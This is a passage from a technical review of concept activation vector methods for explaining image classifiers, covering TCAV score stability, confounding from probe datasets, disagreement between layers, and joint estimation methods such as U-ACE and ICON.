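Schnoor and colleagues compared the methods in the bird experiment mentioned earlier, which used 250 samples of 40, 160 or 400 examples for each of ten attributes and ten species. They used a ResNet18 with fixed activations and trained the layers after it three times from different random seeds. Multi-run TCAV divided each sample into five batches, so the smallest samples had only eight images per batch.

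As predicted, the mean-matching soft vote gave almost the same average scores as multi-run TCAV, and its scores varied least. Ordinary TCAV varied most at every sample size.

To measure accuracy, they took the correct sign for each photo from a CAV computed with a much larger set of images. They computed this reference CAV in two ways. The first was the difference between all images with the attribute and all images without it. That direction may partly represent species, since some species have an attribute far more often than others. The second was the difference within each species, averaged over species.

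Schnoor and colleagues scored each vote by its squared distance from the correct sign, coded as 0 or 1. The posterior setting did best against the first reference, and the mean-matching setting was generally more reliable against the second. This makes sense because a cautious vote has a smaller error when the CAV points in a somewhat wrong direction. Against the second reference, the error of some soft-vote scores rose slightly as the number of examples grew. The researchers explain that less random error made the difference between the two directions more visible.

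Smoothing hardly changed the overall ranking of concepts. Rank correlations were close to 1 between the mean-matching scores and multi-run TCAV, and between the posterior scores and ordinary TCAV. Soft votes therefore probably won't reveal a different top concept when the scores are well separated. These correlations compare methods, so they don't measure how often two attributes with similar scores swapped places between samples, which is where soft votes ought to help most.

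### Whether to split the photos

The two groups disagree on how to get a stable score, for example to rank concepts. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing a fixed number of reference photos among several runs, and using a single large run only when the goal is a stable CAV. Schnoor and colleagues recommend a single CAV from all the examples for either goal.

The two papers disagree partly because they compare different things. Wenkmann and Garreau compare one run of yes-or-no votes with an average of several runs, and they judge by variance alone. Schnoor and colleagues also include soft votes, and they count the pull towards 0.5 as an error as well as the variance. The table shows how this affects the example with striped and zigzagged. It gives the probability of ranking the two concepts correctly with 7,500 reference photos, assuming that the borderline photos all get the same vote and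 the other photos' votes are certain.

| Method | Borderline photos are neutral (zigzagged should be first) | Borderline photos have sensitivity 0.004 (striped should be first) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no votes, one CAV | 50% | 81% |
| Multi-run, 25 runs of 300 | 99.3% | 4% |
| Soft votes, mean-matching for 25 runs | over 99.9% | under 1% |
| Soft votes, posterior | 75% | 58% |

No method does well in both columns, and an analyst usually can't tell which column applies. Multi-run TCAV and the mean-matching soft vote rank zigzagged first in both. That ranking is better if a sensitivity of 0.004 is too small to matter, as it often will be. An analyst who wants the ranking that a perfect CAV would give should train one CAV on all the photos and report that striped and zigzagged are too close to separate.

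Wenkmann and Garreau's advice is sound for someone who has already chosen yes-or-no votes and wants repeatable scores, as long as many photos are borderline. If most photos respond clearly to the concept, splitting adds noise and bias for little benefit. When the standard errors are easy to compute, as they are for the difference of means, the mean-matching soft vote estimates the same score as multi-run TCAV with less variance and only one CAV.

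Support vector machines, by contrast, produce directions that vary with the random seed as well as with the examples, and they have no equally simple formula for the standard error. Repeated runs capture both kinds of variation, so multi-run TCAV is the safer choice there, though it takes longer. In Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, doubling the number of runs increased the computing time by a factor of about 1.5.

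Another reason to compute standard errors is that averaging runs that share the same 50 concept images can't reduce the error that comes from having so few. If σ is 0.4 in both groups, 50 concept images contribute 0.057 to the standard error of a sensitivity, while 500 reference photos contribute 0.018. The agreement between runs reflects only the error from the reference photos. The formula for τ includes both contributions, so soft votes stay closer to one half when there are few concept images.

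### Averaging gradients over noisy inputs

All these methods deal with noise in the CAV. The gradient can be erratic too. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) explains that a network's slope may fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, so the slope at one point means less than the average slope nearby. A method called SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

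SmoothGrad = (1/*k*) Σⱼ ∇*f*(*x* + noiseⱼ)

where *f* is the network's output, *x* the input and *k* the number of noisy copies. In practice this makes maps of important pixels less noisy.

An invented example shows how the same problem could affect TCAV. Suppose the zebra logit is *t* + 0.01 sin(1000*t*), where *t* is the amount of stripes. Any increase in *t* of more than 0.02 raises the logit. But the slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000*t*), ranges from −9 to 11 and is positive for only 53 percent of values of *t*, so the TCAV score would be about 0.53. Averaging the slope over many nearby points gives a value close to 1, so every photo counts as a yes vote.

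New reference photos wouldn't reveal this error, because the gradients stay the same from run to run. Averaging the gradients might still make scores more stable by moving some sensitivities away from zero, but it would make no difference where all the later layers are linear. The analyst would also have to choose how much noise to add, because too little leaves the fluctuations in place and too much mixes in the slopes of quite different images.

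There seems to be no published test of whether this makes TCAV scores or rankings more reliable. The closest work is on concepts found automatically. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) and *Sparks of Explainability* both include a version of SmoothGrad among their measures of concept importance, but add the noise to the concept coefficients (how much of each concept an image contains) rather than to the image. They also include VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average.

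*Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) addresses the same weakness in TCAV itself by replacing the gradient at a single point with integrated gradients, which also smooth out small fluctuations.

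## Errors that more samples do not remove

Averaging more runs or collecting more photos makes a ranking more repeatable, but it doesn't help if every run measures something other than the intended concept. Suppose everything in a photo adds its own fixed vector to the activations, one for a dog, one for a sofa and so on. The difference of means for "dog" is then

*v* = dog + Σ (share of dog photos showing *c* − share of reference photos showing *c*) × *c*

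where *c* runs over everything else that the photos show. If 40 percent of the dog photos and 10 percent of the reference photos show a sofa, the CAV is the dog vector plus 0.3 times the sofa vector. In another collection the shares might be 5 and 25 percent, which gives the dog vector minus 0.2 times the sofa vector. If the living-room logit responds only to sofas, dogs seem to raise it according to one collection and to lower it according to the other. More photos estimate these shares more precisely but don't make them equal.

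### One network, two collections of photos

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two different probe datasets to explain the same network, a ResNet18 that sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene. The datasets, both parts of Broden, were ADE20k, with 19,733 labelled images, and Pascal, with 10,103.

They first fitted a simple model that predicts the network's output from the concept labels, and listed the concepts with the largest weights. Three of the ten scenes they show are:

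| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The two lists never shared more than one concept, although the same concept came first in both for five of the ten scenes. Some of the difference may come from the vocabulary, because a dataset includes only the concepts its annotators labelled.

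The CAVs also differed between ADE20k and Pascal. Across 32 concepts, their average cosine similarity was only 0.08 or 0.09 (the text and the results table differ slightly), and the two CAVs for "rock" were almost exactly at right angles. Yet the classifiers worked well. Given one image with the concept and one without, they scored the image with the concept higher 92 percent of the time on ADE20k and 88 percent on Pascal.

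Part of this gap may be sampling noise. In *FastCAV*'s experiments on other networks, SVM directions had an average similarity of only 0.22 to 0.45 even when the concept images stayed the same. Comparing CAVs from two halves of ADE20k would show how much of the gap comes from changing the dataset.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is a difference in how often things appear in each dataset. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of the Pascal images but 0.5 percent of the ADE20k images. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data.

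Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts in these datasets are harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" consisted of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by finding the toilet first. They therefore want explanations to use only concepts that are easy to learn. This may be too strict, since a network can combine several unreliable cues into a reliable one.

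### The same network with a changing correlation

Rane and colleagues have since tested more directly how the probe dataset affects the scores. They analysed the skin-cancer network that had never seen the microscope artefact in training, using nine versions of the test images. They pasted the artefact into more of the melanoma images in each successive version, so its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The network stayed the same, so the artefact's importance should have too.

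Importance was measured as the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5 and expressed as a share of the total for nine artefacts and nine classes. With linear probes, which use accuracy instead, the artefact's share rose with the correlation and reached 12 percent. With CAVs, whether from a classifier or the difference of means, the share stayed high and fluctuated.

Another test used the network that had learned to rely on the microscope artefact. Timestamps, which no network had seen in training, were pasted into more and more of the images that contained the artefact. With the difference of means, the timestamp received about 9 percent of the total importance, more than the 5.6 percent that each of the 18 items would get in an equal division. With classifier CAVs, its share varied between 0.5 and 11 percent from one version of the data to another.

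Rane and colleagues assume that the correct importance is zero in both tests. That is plausible but not certain, because an unfamiliar object can still change a network's output. A high score that stayed the same across versions could therefore be partly right, but changes in the score between versions are errors, since only the probe dataset changed.

Matching the concept dataset to the training data, as advised, avoids strange images but also reproduces any correlations in that data. If most melanoma photos in the training data contain a ruler, the "ruler" CAV from a matched dataset will partly represent melanoma.

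### Balancing the examples

The same problem arises whenever a concept is more common in some classes than in others. Let *p*ₖ be the share of concept images that come from class *k*, and *q*ₖ the share of reference images. Let *c*ₖ be the average activations of that class without the concept, and *d*ₖ the difference between its images with the concept and those without. The difference of means is then exactly

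*m*₊ − *m*₋ = Σₖ *p*ₖ*d*ₖ + Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)*c*ₖ

The first sum describes the concept, and the second describes the classes in which it is common.

Suppose an analyst has 100 photos of each of two bird species, and a yellow belly appears in 90 photos of species A but only 10 of species B. The photos with a yellow belly are the concept images and the rest are the reference images, so species A supplies 90 percent of the concept images and 10 percent of the reference images. A yellow belly raises neuron 1 by 1 in both species, and other features of species A raise neuron 2 by 1. The pooled difference of means is therefore (1, 0.8).

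If the gradient of species A's logit is (−0.2, 1), the computed sensitivity to "yellow belly" is −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, but a yellow belly by itself lowers this logit by 0.2. With 10,000 photos of each species and the same proportions, it would still be 0.6.

The analyst can remove the second sum by computing the difference within each species and averaging the results. This gives the direction (1, 0) and a sensitivity of −0.2. Schnoor and colleagues used both kinds of direction as references in their bird study, and they note that soft votes can't remove this confounding.

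Balancing also changes what the CAV measures. It compares yellow-bellied birds with other birds of the same species, so a species in which every bird has a yellow belly is excluded. Balancing "striped" by animal species would exclude zebras, because there are no photos of zebras without stripes. Every remaining species counts equally, so those with only a few photos can make the direction noisier. Balancing by species doesn't remove other correlations, for example if yellow-bellied birds sit on green leaves more often.

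The balanced direction is better for testing whether a yellow belly itself affects the logit. The pooled direction describes what typically distinguishes yellow-bellied birds from others, including their species. A ranking that mixes the two would compare scores that measure different things.

### What the reference images contribute

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show how much the reference images matter in a medical case. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma and computed CAVs for 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures (visible blood vessels). They used 70 images per concept and 30 random seeds.

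The classifiers were only 50 to 65 percent accurate when the reference images were random skin images. Nicolson and colleagues then used images in which doctors had marked the feature as absent, which raised accuracy to between 60 and 75 percent. But the CAV for regular vascular structures was now more similar to the CAV for irregular vascular structures than to any other, even though the two concepts are opposites. This did not happen with random reference images.

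Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of CAVs can give meaningful scores for the medical concepts, although the TCAV scores themselves showed no sign of a problem. With both kinds of reference, many scores were consistent across layers, and the irregular or atypical features had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect.

The CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels may be similar because they share reference images. Both sets of concept images show blood vessels and the reference images don't, so both CAVs should contain a direction for blood vessels in general. An analyst who wants to know whether regularity matters could contrast regular with irregular vessels directly.

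### Concepts that overlap inside the network

To study overlap under controlled conditions, Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a collection of artificial images showing several coloured and textured shapes. Colour, texture and shape define the classes, such as "striped triangles", so a network must use these properties correctly to be accurate.

In networks trained on three versions of the data, the cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" rose as the two concepts became more closely associated in the data. When all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely, the CAVs showed no positive association. When triangles were the only shape that could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When red things were always triangles and triangles always red, the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

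Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement, and it affected the TCAV scores. In the network trained on images where all combinations were equally likely, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers for the class "striped triangles". In the network trained on images where only triangles could be red, "red" scored high as well. That network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely to use colour.

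This is good evidence that the network doesn't need red to find a striped triangle, but it might still use red as an extra cue. In its training data, anything red was a triangle, so using colour would never have caused a mistake. Red striped squares would be a better test, because a network that uses colour should sometimes mistake them for striped triangles.

Red squares would also help show where the overlap comes from. If the images used to compute the CAV follow the same rule as the training data, every red shape in them is a triangle. The formula from the dogs and sofas example then predicts that the "red" CAV contains some "triangle", even if the network stores the two concepts separately. Adding red squares to the concept images would remove that part of the overlap.

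CAVs for concepts that exclude each other often had negative cosine similarity. Nicolson and colleagues infer that the network has learned that something red can't also be blue or green. The way analysts compute CAVs can also produce negative similarity. Suppose each image has one of three equally common colours, and the network represents the colours as directions at right angles with equal strength. Subtracting the mean for all other images from the mean for red images gives a CAV along red − ½ blue − ½ green. The same calculation for blue gives blue − ½ red − ½ green. The cosine similarity of these CAVs is −0.5, although the network treats the colours as independent. A class that depends only on the absence of blue would therefore appear sensitive to red.

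Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing all the CAVs with one another and checking whether the similarities make sense. If two concepts have very similar CAVs, a high score for one may actually be due to the other. Estimating correlated concepts jointly can help separate them, but not if they always occur together.

### Where the concept appears in the image

In a convolutional network, a CAV has one number for every channel at every position in the grid of activations. Nicolson and colleagues calculate the length of the part of the CAV that belongs to each position:

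spatial norm at position (*i*, *j*) = √(Σ over channels *k* of *v*ᵢⱼₖ²)

Conceptual sensitivity is a sum over all positions in the grid. If the CAV's norm is close to zero on the right-hand side, the gradient there hardly affects the score. For example, if every striped object in the concept images is on the left, the CAV represents stripes on the left and may miss a network's response to stripes on the right, however many such images the analyst collects.

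Experiments confirmed that the CAV depends on where the concept appears in the images. Its norms were even on average when stripes could appear anywhere, but large on one side when the concept appeared only on that side. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores for stripes and triangles on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. This difference is correct here because the class depends on position. An analyst can therefore deliberately use such CAVs to test whether position matters to a network.

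In the melanoma network, the norms for the medical concepts were largest in the centre, where the skin lesion is. The norms for dark borders, which can appear on any side of a photo, were large only at the top in the earlier layers. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that the concept images were biased and recomputed the CAVs after flipping images at random. The classifiers became more accurate, and the scores for the possible confounders were significant in more layers, but the norms remained lopsided. The network itself may store the top border differently from the others.

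A CAV can depend on position even when its norm is the same at every position. For example, its vectors on the left and right might have equal lengths but use different channels. Nicolson and colleagues also warn that their maps average over many runs, so individual CAVs can favour one side even when the average looks uniform.

### When layers disagree

A ranking usually comes from one layer, and another layer may give a different ranking. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to find solid red squares and tested the concept "cross". Crosses appeared to raise the logit when tested in one layer and to lower it in the next, although classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93 percent accuracy in every layer.

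They measure how often this happens with a consistency score:

*C* = |2*p* − 1|

where *p* is the share of layers in which the TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs. If all layers are on the same side, *C* is 1. If they split evenly, it is 0. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet50 trained on ordinary photographs, so on average about 92 to 93 percent of the layers were on the majority side. But 23 percent of the scores for Elements and 14 percent of those for ResNet50 were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority.

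This measure records only the direction of the effect. Striped and zigzagged could both raise the zebra logit at two layers and still be ranked in opposite orders, so the rate of disagreement between rankings is probably higher than these figures.

Some disagreement is almost unavoidable. Let *f* be the part of the network between two layers, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ the CAVs before and after it. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs consistent if

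*f*(*a* + *v*₁) = *f*(*a*) + *v*₂

for every image. They prove that this requires *f* to be linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with each step of *v*₁, which is very unlikely in a real network. In ResNet50, even a *v*₂ optimised to satisfy the equation left an error. TCAV needs much less than this, since it uses only signs.

Adding stripes to a photo changes the zebra logit by a certain amount, whichever layer the analyst studies. If each CAV matched the change that the stripes cause in its layer, small steps along both CAVs would give the same sign. By the chain rule, the sensitivity at the earlier layer is

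*S*₁ = ∇*h*₂·(*Jv*₁)

where ∇*h*₂ is the gradient at the later layer and *J* contains the slopes of the later activations with respect to the earlier ones. The sensitivity at the later layer is ∇*h*₂·*v*₂. For a single photo, opposite signs therefore mean that *Jv*₁ and *v*₂ point in different directions. For example, if *Jv*₁ is (1, −2), *v*₂ is (1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 1), the sensitivities are −1 and 1.

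Two CAVs for the same concept may give different scores because one is inaccurate, for example because its classifier added weights that cancel noise. In that case the disagreement is an error. But the CAVs may also represent different aspects of the concept. An early "striped" CAV might represent any parallel lines, including fences, while a later one represents striped fur. More parallel lines might not affect the tiger logit, but more striped fur might raise it. Both scores would then be correct, and striped fur would matter only at the later stage.

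This could explain another ResNet50 result. At a late layer, stripes appeared to raise the logits for tiger and leopard, but earlier layers showed no sensitivity to stripes. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different components of a concept, though they didn't identify the components.

Layers can also differ in what they actually encode. The skin-cancer network that filters out the microscope artefact retains little information about it in the last layers, so the TCAV score of a microscope CAV there means little. Checking the accuracy of the CAV's classifier at each layer can reveal such cases.

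Classifier accuracy doesn't always show which layer's result to trust. In the melanoma network, results at one layer suggested that rulers raise the logit, and results at a later layer suggested that they lower it, but the two classifiers' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. Nicolson and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusion about rulers from this. They recommend computing CAVs at several layers, because an analyst who had tested only one would have seen a clear result and missed the conflict.

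### Forcing the layers to agree

*GCAV* (August 2025) tries to remove the disagreement between layers by computing one global CAV for all of them. For each layer, it trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a CAV into a shorter list of numbers and reconstructs it. A second network learns to make a concept's lists similar across layers, and a third combines them into a global CAV. The autoencoders then convert the global CAV into a direction for each layer, and the analyst uses these directions to compute ordinary TCAV scores.

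For nine pairs of a class and a concept, each tested in three image networks, the standard deviation of the scores across layers fell in all 27 cases. The table shows some of the results for zebra.

| Network | Concept | Average score, before and after | Standard deviation across layers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | dotted | 0.46, 0.37 | 0.218, 0.019 |
| GoogLeNet | striped | 0.78, 0.70 | 0.185, 0.042 |
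| GoogLeNet | zigzagged | 0.65, 0.50 | 0.232, 0.027 |
| MobileNetV2 | striped | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.145, 0.017 |
| MobileNetV2 | zigzagged | 0.62, 0.63 | 0.095, 0.031 |

In GoogLeNet, the method lowered the scores of "dotted" and "zigzagged" and widened the lead of "striped". In MobileNetV2, "zigzagged" ranked first with or without the method, so the method made a questionable order more stable. Across the three networks and three classes, it never reversed the order of the average scores, although "striped" and "zigzagged" ended up tied in the third network. Averaging the ordinary TCAV scores over the layers would have given nearly the same rankings.

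The smaller spread is also only weak evidence that the scores are more accurate, because the training procedure penalises differences between layers. A second penalty keeps each layer's direction close to its original CAV, but it has only a third of the weight. If striped fur matters in late layers and parallel lines don't matter in early ones, training still pushes the two scores together. A test on networks where the concepts' true importance is known, such as those trained on Elements, would show whether the scores move closer to the truth as they converge.

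Deliberate tampering can also shift concept scores. *GCAV* reports one test of this, in which the global scores moved less than ordinary TCAV scores but still rose considerably.

An analyst who uses a global CAV should also report the original scores for each layer. A concept that scores 0.5 in the early layers and 0.9 in an equal number of late layers has the same average as one that scores 0.7 in every layer, but the network may use the two concepts very differently.

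## Estimating all concepts together, with their uncertainty

Most of the scores described so far measure each concept separately. If two concepts usually appear in the same photos, each one's score can include the other's effect. Fitting all the concepts at once can separate their effects, but the estimates become noisier and depend on which concepts the analyst lists.

### How one concept gets credit for another

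Suppose an analyst measures the amounts of two concepts in each photo and scales both to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The amounts have a correlation of 0.9, and the logit equals the first amount plus unrelated noise. A regression on the second concept alone gives it a weight of 0.9, although the logit doesn't depend on it. A regression on both concepts has to satisfy two equations:

*b*₁ + 0.9*b*₂ = 1

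0.9*b*₁ + *b*₂ = 0.9

The solution is *b*₁ = 1 and *b*₂ = 0, which is correct.

The joint fit is less precise because we can tell which concept matters only from photos in which the two amounts differ, and those differences are small. The variance of each weight is about 5.3 times (1/(1 − 0.81)) what it would be if the concepts were uncorrelated. With 100 photos and noise of variance 1, the standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.23.

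A ranking depends on the difference between the weights, which is even less certain. The difference has a standard error of 0.45, compared with 0.14 for uncorrelated concepts. The standard error of the sum is only 0.10, so an analyst can be confident that the pair matters without knowing which concept should rank first.

A concept can be important when scored alone but not when scored jointly with others. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, give the example of a dog classifier whose output depends on "stick", but no longer does once we take "tail" and "paws" into account. Similarly, deleting a concept from the input may not remove its effect, because the model can infer it from related concepts. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) points out that a language model may still infer a person's race from their name.

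Teneggi and Sulam test both kinds of dependence by betting. For the joint version, a program replaces each photo's amount of "stick" with a random value that is plausible given the other concepts. It then bets that it can tell the real combination of prediction and amounts from the altered one. If "stick" adds nothing, the bets are fair, so a program that starts with 1 unit has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. Concepts whose bets reach their target sooner rank higher. To limit false discoveries among 20 concepts, the target is 400 units for the first discovery, 200 for the second and so on.

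This tests the network's own predictions without assuming that they are a weighted sum of concepts. But Teneggi and Sulam have no proof that the order in which concepts reach their targets is reliable. The result also depends on how the program compares the combinations. In one simulation, a version limited to linear patterns never detected a concept that mattered, however strong its effect.

A joint fit also can't correct for a common cause that isn't among the listed concepts. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, consider hidden causes that affect both the photos and the concept labels. They replace each label with its average for the photo's class, so that hidden causes unrelated to the class cancel out. In simulated data, the error from confounding persisted as the sample grew, and their correction reduced it.

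They suggest using the same averages for TCAV. But class averages contain only class information, so a "yellow belly" CAV trained on them would represent the bird's species even more strongly, which is the error that balancing the examples within each species removes.

### How U-ACE works

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, fit all the concepts to the logit and reduce the weights of those that are hard to measure. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Concept Explanations (U-ACE), needs a probe dataset and a list of concept names, but no labelled examples. It has five steps:

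1. Compare each photo with each concept's name using CLIP, a model that turns images and phrases into comparable vectors. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is cos θ.
2. Find the direction in the network's last layer before the logits whose readings best match CLIP's across all the photos. The cosine similarity between the two lists of readings is cos α, which is close to 1 if the network encodes the concept well. The estimated amount of the concept in a photo is *m* = cos θ cos α, and its error is *e* = sin θ sin α.
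3. Average *e* over the photos to get *ē* for each concept. As the prior for the concept's weight, use a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance λ/*ē*².
4. Update the prior using the logits. The posterior is a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ.
5. Set small weights to zero, as long as this costs little accuracy, and rank the concepts by posterior mean divided by posterior standard deviation.

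The formulas for the posterior are

Σ⁻¹ = β*CC*ᵀ + diag(*ē*₁², …, *ē*ₖ²)/λ

μ = βΣ*Cy*

where *C* contains the estimated amounts, with a row for each concept and a column for each photo, and *y* contains the logits. The larger β is, the more closely the weights have to fit the logits. The method chooses β and λ by maximum likelihood.

Suppose a photo has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "striped". If cos α is 0.9, the amount is 0.54 with an error of 0.35. If cos α is 0.5, the amount falls to 0.30 and the error rises to 0.69. These formulas assume that the network's activations are roughly a rotated version of CLIP's, so the errors are approximate.

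The prior keeps measurement errors from changing the predicted logit much. An error of *ē* changes the prediction by the weight times *ē*, so a concept with a large error can have only a small weight. If the amounts of different concepts are uncorrelated, the posterior mean is

μₖ = (ordinary least-squares weight) × *A*/(*A* + *ē*ₖ²/λ)

where *A* is β times the sum of the concept's squared amounts. Ordinary least squares is regression without a prior. The fraction is always below 1, and it shrinks the weight most for concepts that are hard to measure or rare in the probe dataset.

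### Lists that are too long or too short

Ordinary least squares rarely gives irrelevant concepts a weight of exactly zero. Suppose the one relevant concept has a weight of 1, and the weights of irrelevant concepts vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each irrelevant weight has a 97.7 percent chance of being below 1, so the relevant concept ranks first 79 percent of the time with 10 irrelevant concepts, 32 percent with 50 and 10 percent with 100.

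A longer list also makes each weight noisier. With 1,000 photos and uncorrelated concepts, the variance of each weight more than triples when the list grows from 10 concepts to 700. Some irrelevant concepts will help predict the class by accident. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that even readings along a random direction in the activations contain predictive information.

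Piratla and colleagues prove a version of this result for a network whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Each concept vector equals an average direction *u* plus noise of variance σ². They conclude that the chance of ranking the relevant concept first falls exponentially with the number of concepts under ordinary least squares. U-ACE instead gives each concept a weight of approximately

(*u*·*w*) / (*u*·*u* + λσ²)

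where *w* is the network's own weights. This is zero for every concept whose average direction is at right angles to *w*.

The proof is weaker than it looks because it treats the noisy concept vectors as if they were all at right angles, which amounts to scoring each concept alone. In the proof's example, the relevant concept equals the output exactly, so an exact joint fit would give it a weight of 1 and all the others 0 (unless some concept vectors are combinations of others). The proof also gives U-ACE, but not ordinary least squares, each concept's average direction. Least squares does have the problem in practice, but it comes from variation in the logit that the relevant concepts don't explain and from errors in measuring those concepts.

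A short list of concepts can produce huge weights. Suppose the output is *p*, and the list has two concepts, 0.02*p* + 0.98*q* and 0.01*p* + 0.99*q*, where *q* is something unrelated to the output. Ordinary least squares gives them weights of 99 and −98, because 99 times the first minus 98 times the second is exactly *p*. Both concepts then look very important, although each contains almost none of *p*. U-ACE gives both a weight near zero, because tiny errors in measuring the concepts would ruin a prediction that relies on such large weights.

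Piratla and colleagues produced the same effect with a network that separates red and green images from blue and white ones. They listed only concepts that fit both classes, such as "red or blue". A lasso regression on CLIP's readings gave "red or blue" a weight of −75.4 but gave the equivalent "blue or red" a weight of 21.9. U-ACE gave them weights of 0.1 and 0.

### How well U-ACE ranked concepts

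In the first controlled experiment, Piratla and colleagues trained three networks to tell cars from planes, with the letter "U" on all, half or none of the car photos. U-ACE and the other methods gave "U" less importance for cars as fewer car photos carried the letter, as expected. The researchers then added up to 50 animal names to the 12 original concepts. U-ACE still ranked the original concepts highly, while two competing joint methods got steadily worse.

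The second used the coloured images. When red images were missing from the probe dataset, most methods gave "red" the wrong importance, but U-ACE reported a large uncertainty. It was also less affected than the other methods by irrelevant fruit names.

The competing joint methods, O-CBM and Y-CBM, are adapted from concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts and then use them to predict the class. O-CBM fits a linear classifier to concept readings from the network, and Y-CBM is the lasso regression on CLIP's readings. For tests on real photographs, the researchers used a lasso regression on human-assigned concept labels as the reference. They converted each concept's rank to a number between 0 and 1 and measured how far the ranks were from the reference.

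| Test | TCAV | O-CBM | Y-CBM | U-ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, ADE20k: distance from reference | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Scenes, Pascal: distance from reference | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Scenes: change between the two datasets | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Objects: classes out of 40 with a known incidental feature in the top 10 | not tested | 14 | 22 | 25 |
| Birds: top-10 concepts shared with reference | 1.68 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 1.34 |

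U-ACE did best on scenes, where it had to rank about 730 concepts, and on objects, where it had to rank 2,020 words. Many classes had several incidental features, such as a door in photos of doormats, and finding any one of them counted as a success. On birds, TCAV came closer to the reference than U-ACE, probably because it used labelled examples of fine details that CLIP recognises less reliably.

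The reference isn't a reliable ground truth, because it changed by 0.41 between ADE20k and Pascal even though the network stayed the same. If a method's results are close to the reference, that mainly shows the method doesn't need human labels.

The comparison also depends on the competing methods' settings. With weaker regularisation, O-CBM's ranks changed less between the datasets than U-ACE's, by 0.12, but were much further from the reference. With stronger regularisation, O-CBM's ranks were as close to the reference as U-ACE's on Pascal, but they changed by 0.46 between the datasets. None of the settings tested did as well as U-ACE on all three measures.

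Most of the improvement seems to come from the prior. When Piratla and colleagues replaced U-ACE's regression with a standard Bayesian one, the distances from the reference rose to 0.39 and 0.40. Yet the error estimates behind the prior are rough. For 215 concepts, their cosine similarity to the error rates of classifiers trained on human labels was only 0.36. Retraining the concept vectors 100 times gave even worse estimates, with a similarity of −0.13.

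Later work has mostly used uncertainty in training concept bottleneck models. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a language model to label the concepts and estimates how reliable each label is. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) describes related methods, including BC-LLM, in which a language model proposes concepts and a Bayesian procedure estimates which sets of concepts the data support. These methods build new models, so they don't directly rank concepts for an existing network.

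### Dividing up a layer's variance

The ICON decomposition, which Rane and colleagues published as a preprint in August 2026, reverses the regression and measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains. The analyst labels the photos for all the concepts and includes the outcome, such as the diagnosis, as one of the variables. ICON first standardises every concept and every activation.

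It then uses partial least squares, a method for relating two large sets of variables. The method finds the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of activations that have the largest covariance with each other. It subtracts from each set what that set's sum explains, then repeats the search until a new pair of sums would explain less than 1 percent of the total squared covariance.

Each pair's variance then has to be divided among the original concepts. ICON adds the concepts to a regression one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest squared weight in the pair. Each gets credit only for variance that the earlier ones didn't explain. Adding up the pairs gives

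importance of concept *k* = Σᵢ |γᵢ|² Δᵢₖ / (total variance of the layer)

where Δᵢₖ is the variance that concept *k* adds in pair *i*, and |γᵢ|² converts it into variance of the whole layer. The importances and an unexplained share always add up to 1, which allows comparisons between layers and between yes-or-no and continuous concepts.

The rule gives all shared variance to the stronger concept. The next table compares it with three older rules, using two concepts with a correlation of 0.9 and a single activation that equals either the first concept or the average of both. The numbers are percentages of the activation's variance.

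| Rule | Depends only on the first | Depends equally on both |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone | 100 and 81 | 95 and 95 |
| Only what a concept adds to the other | 19 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 59.5 and 40.5 | 50 and 50 |
| ICON | 100 and 0 | 95 and 5, or 5 and 95 |

ICON gives the right answer in the first case. In the second, chance differences in the sample determine which concept gets 95 percent. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that no calculation can settle which concept should get shared variance, and they chose this rule to reduce false alarms.

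### How ICON was tested

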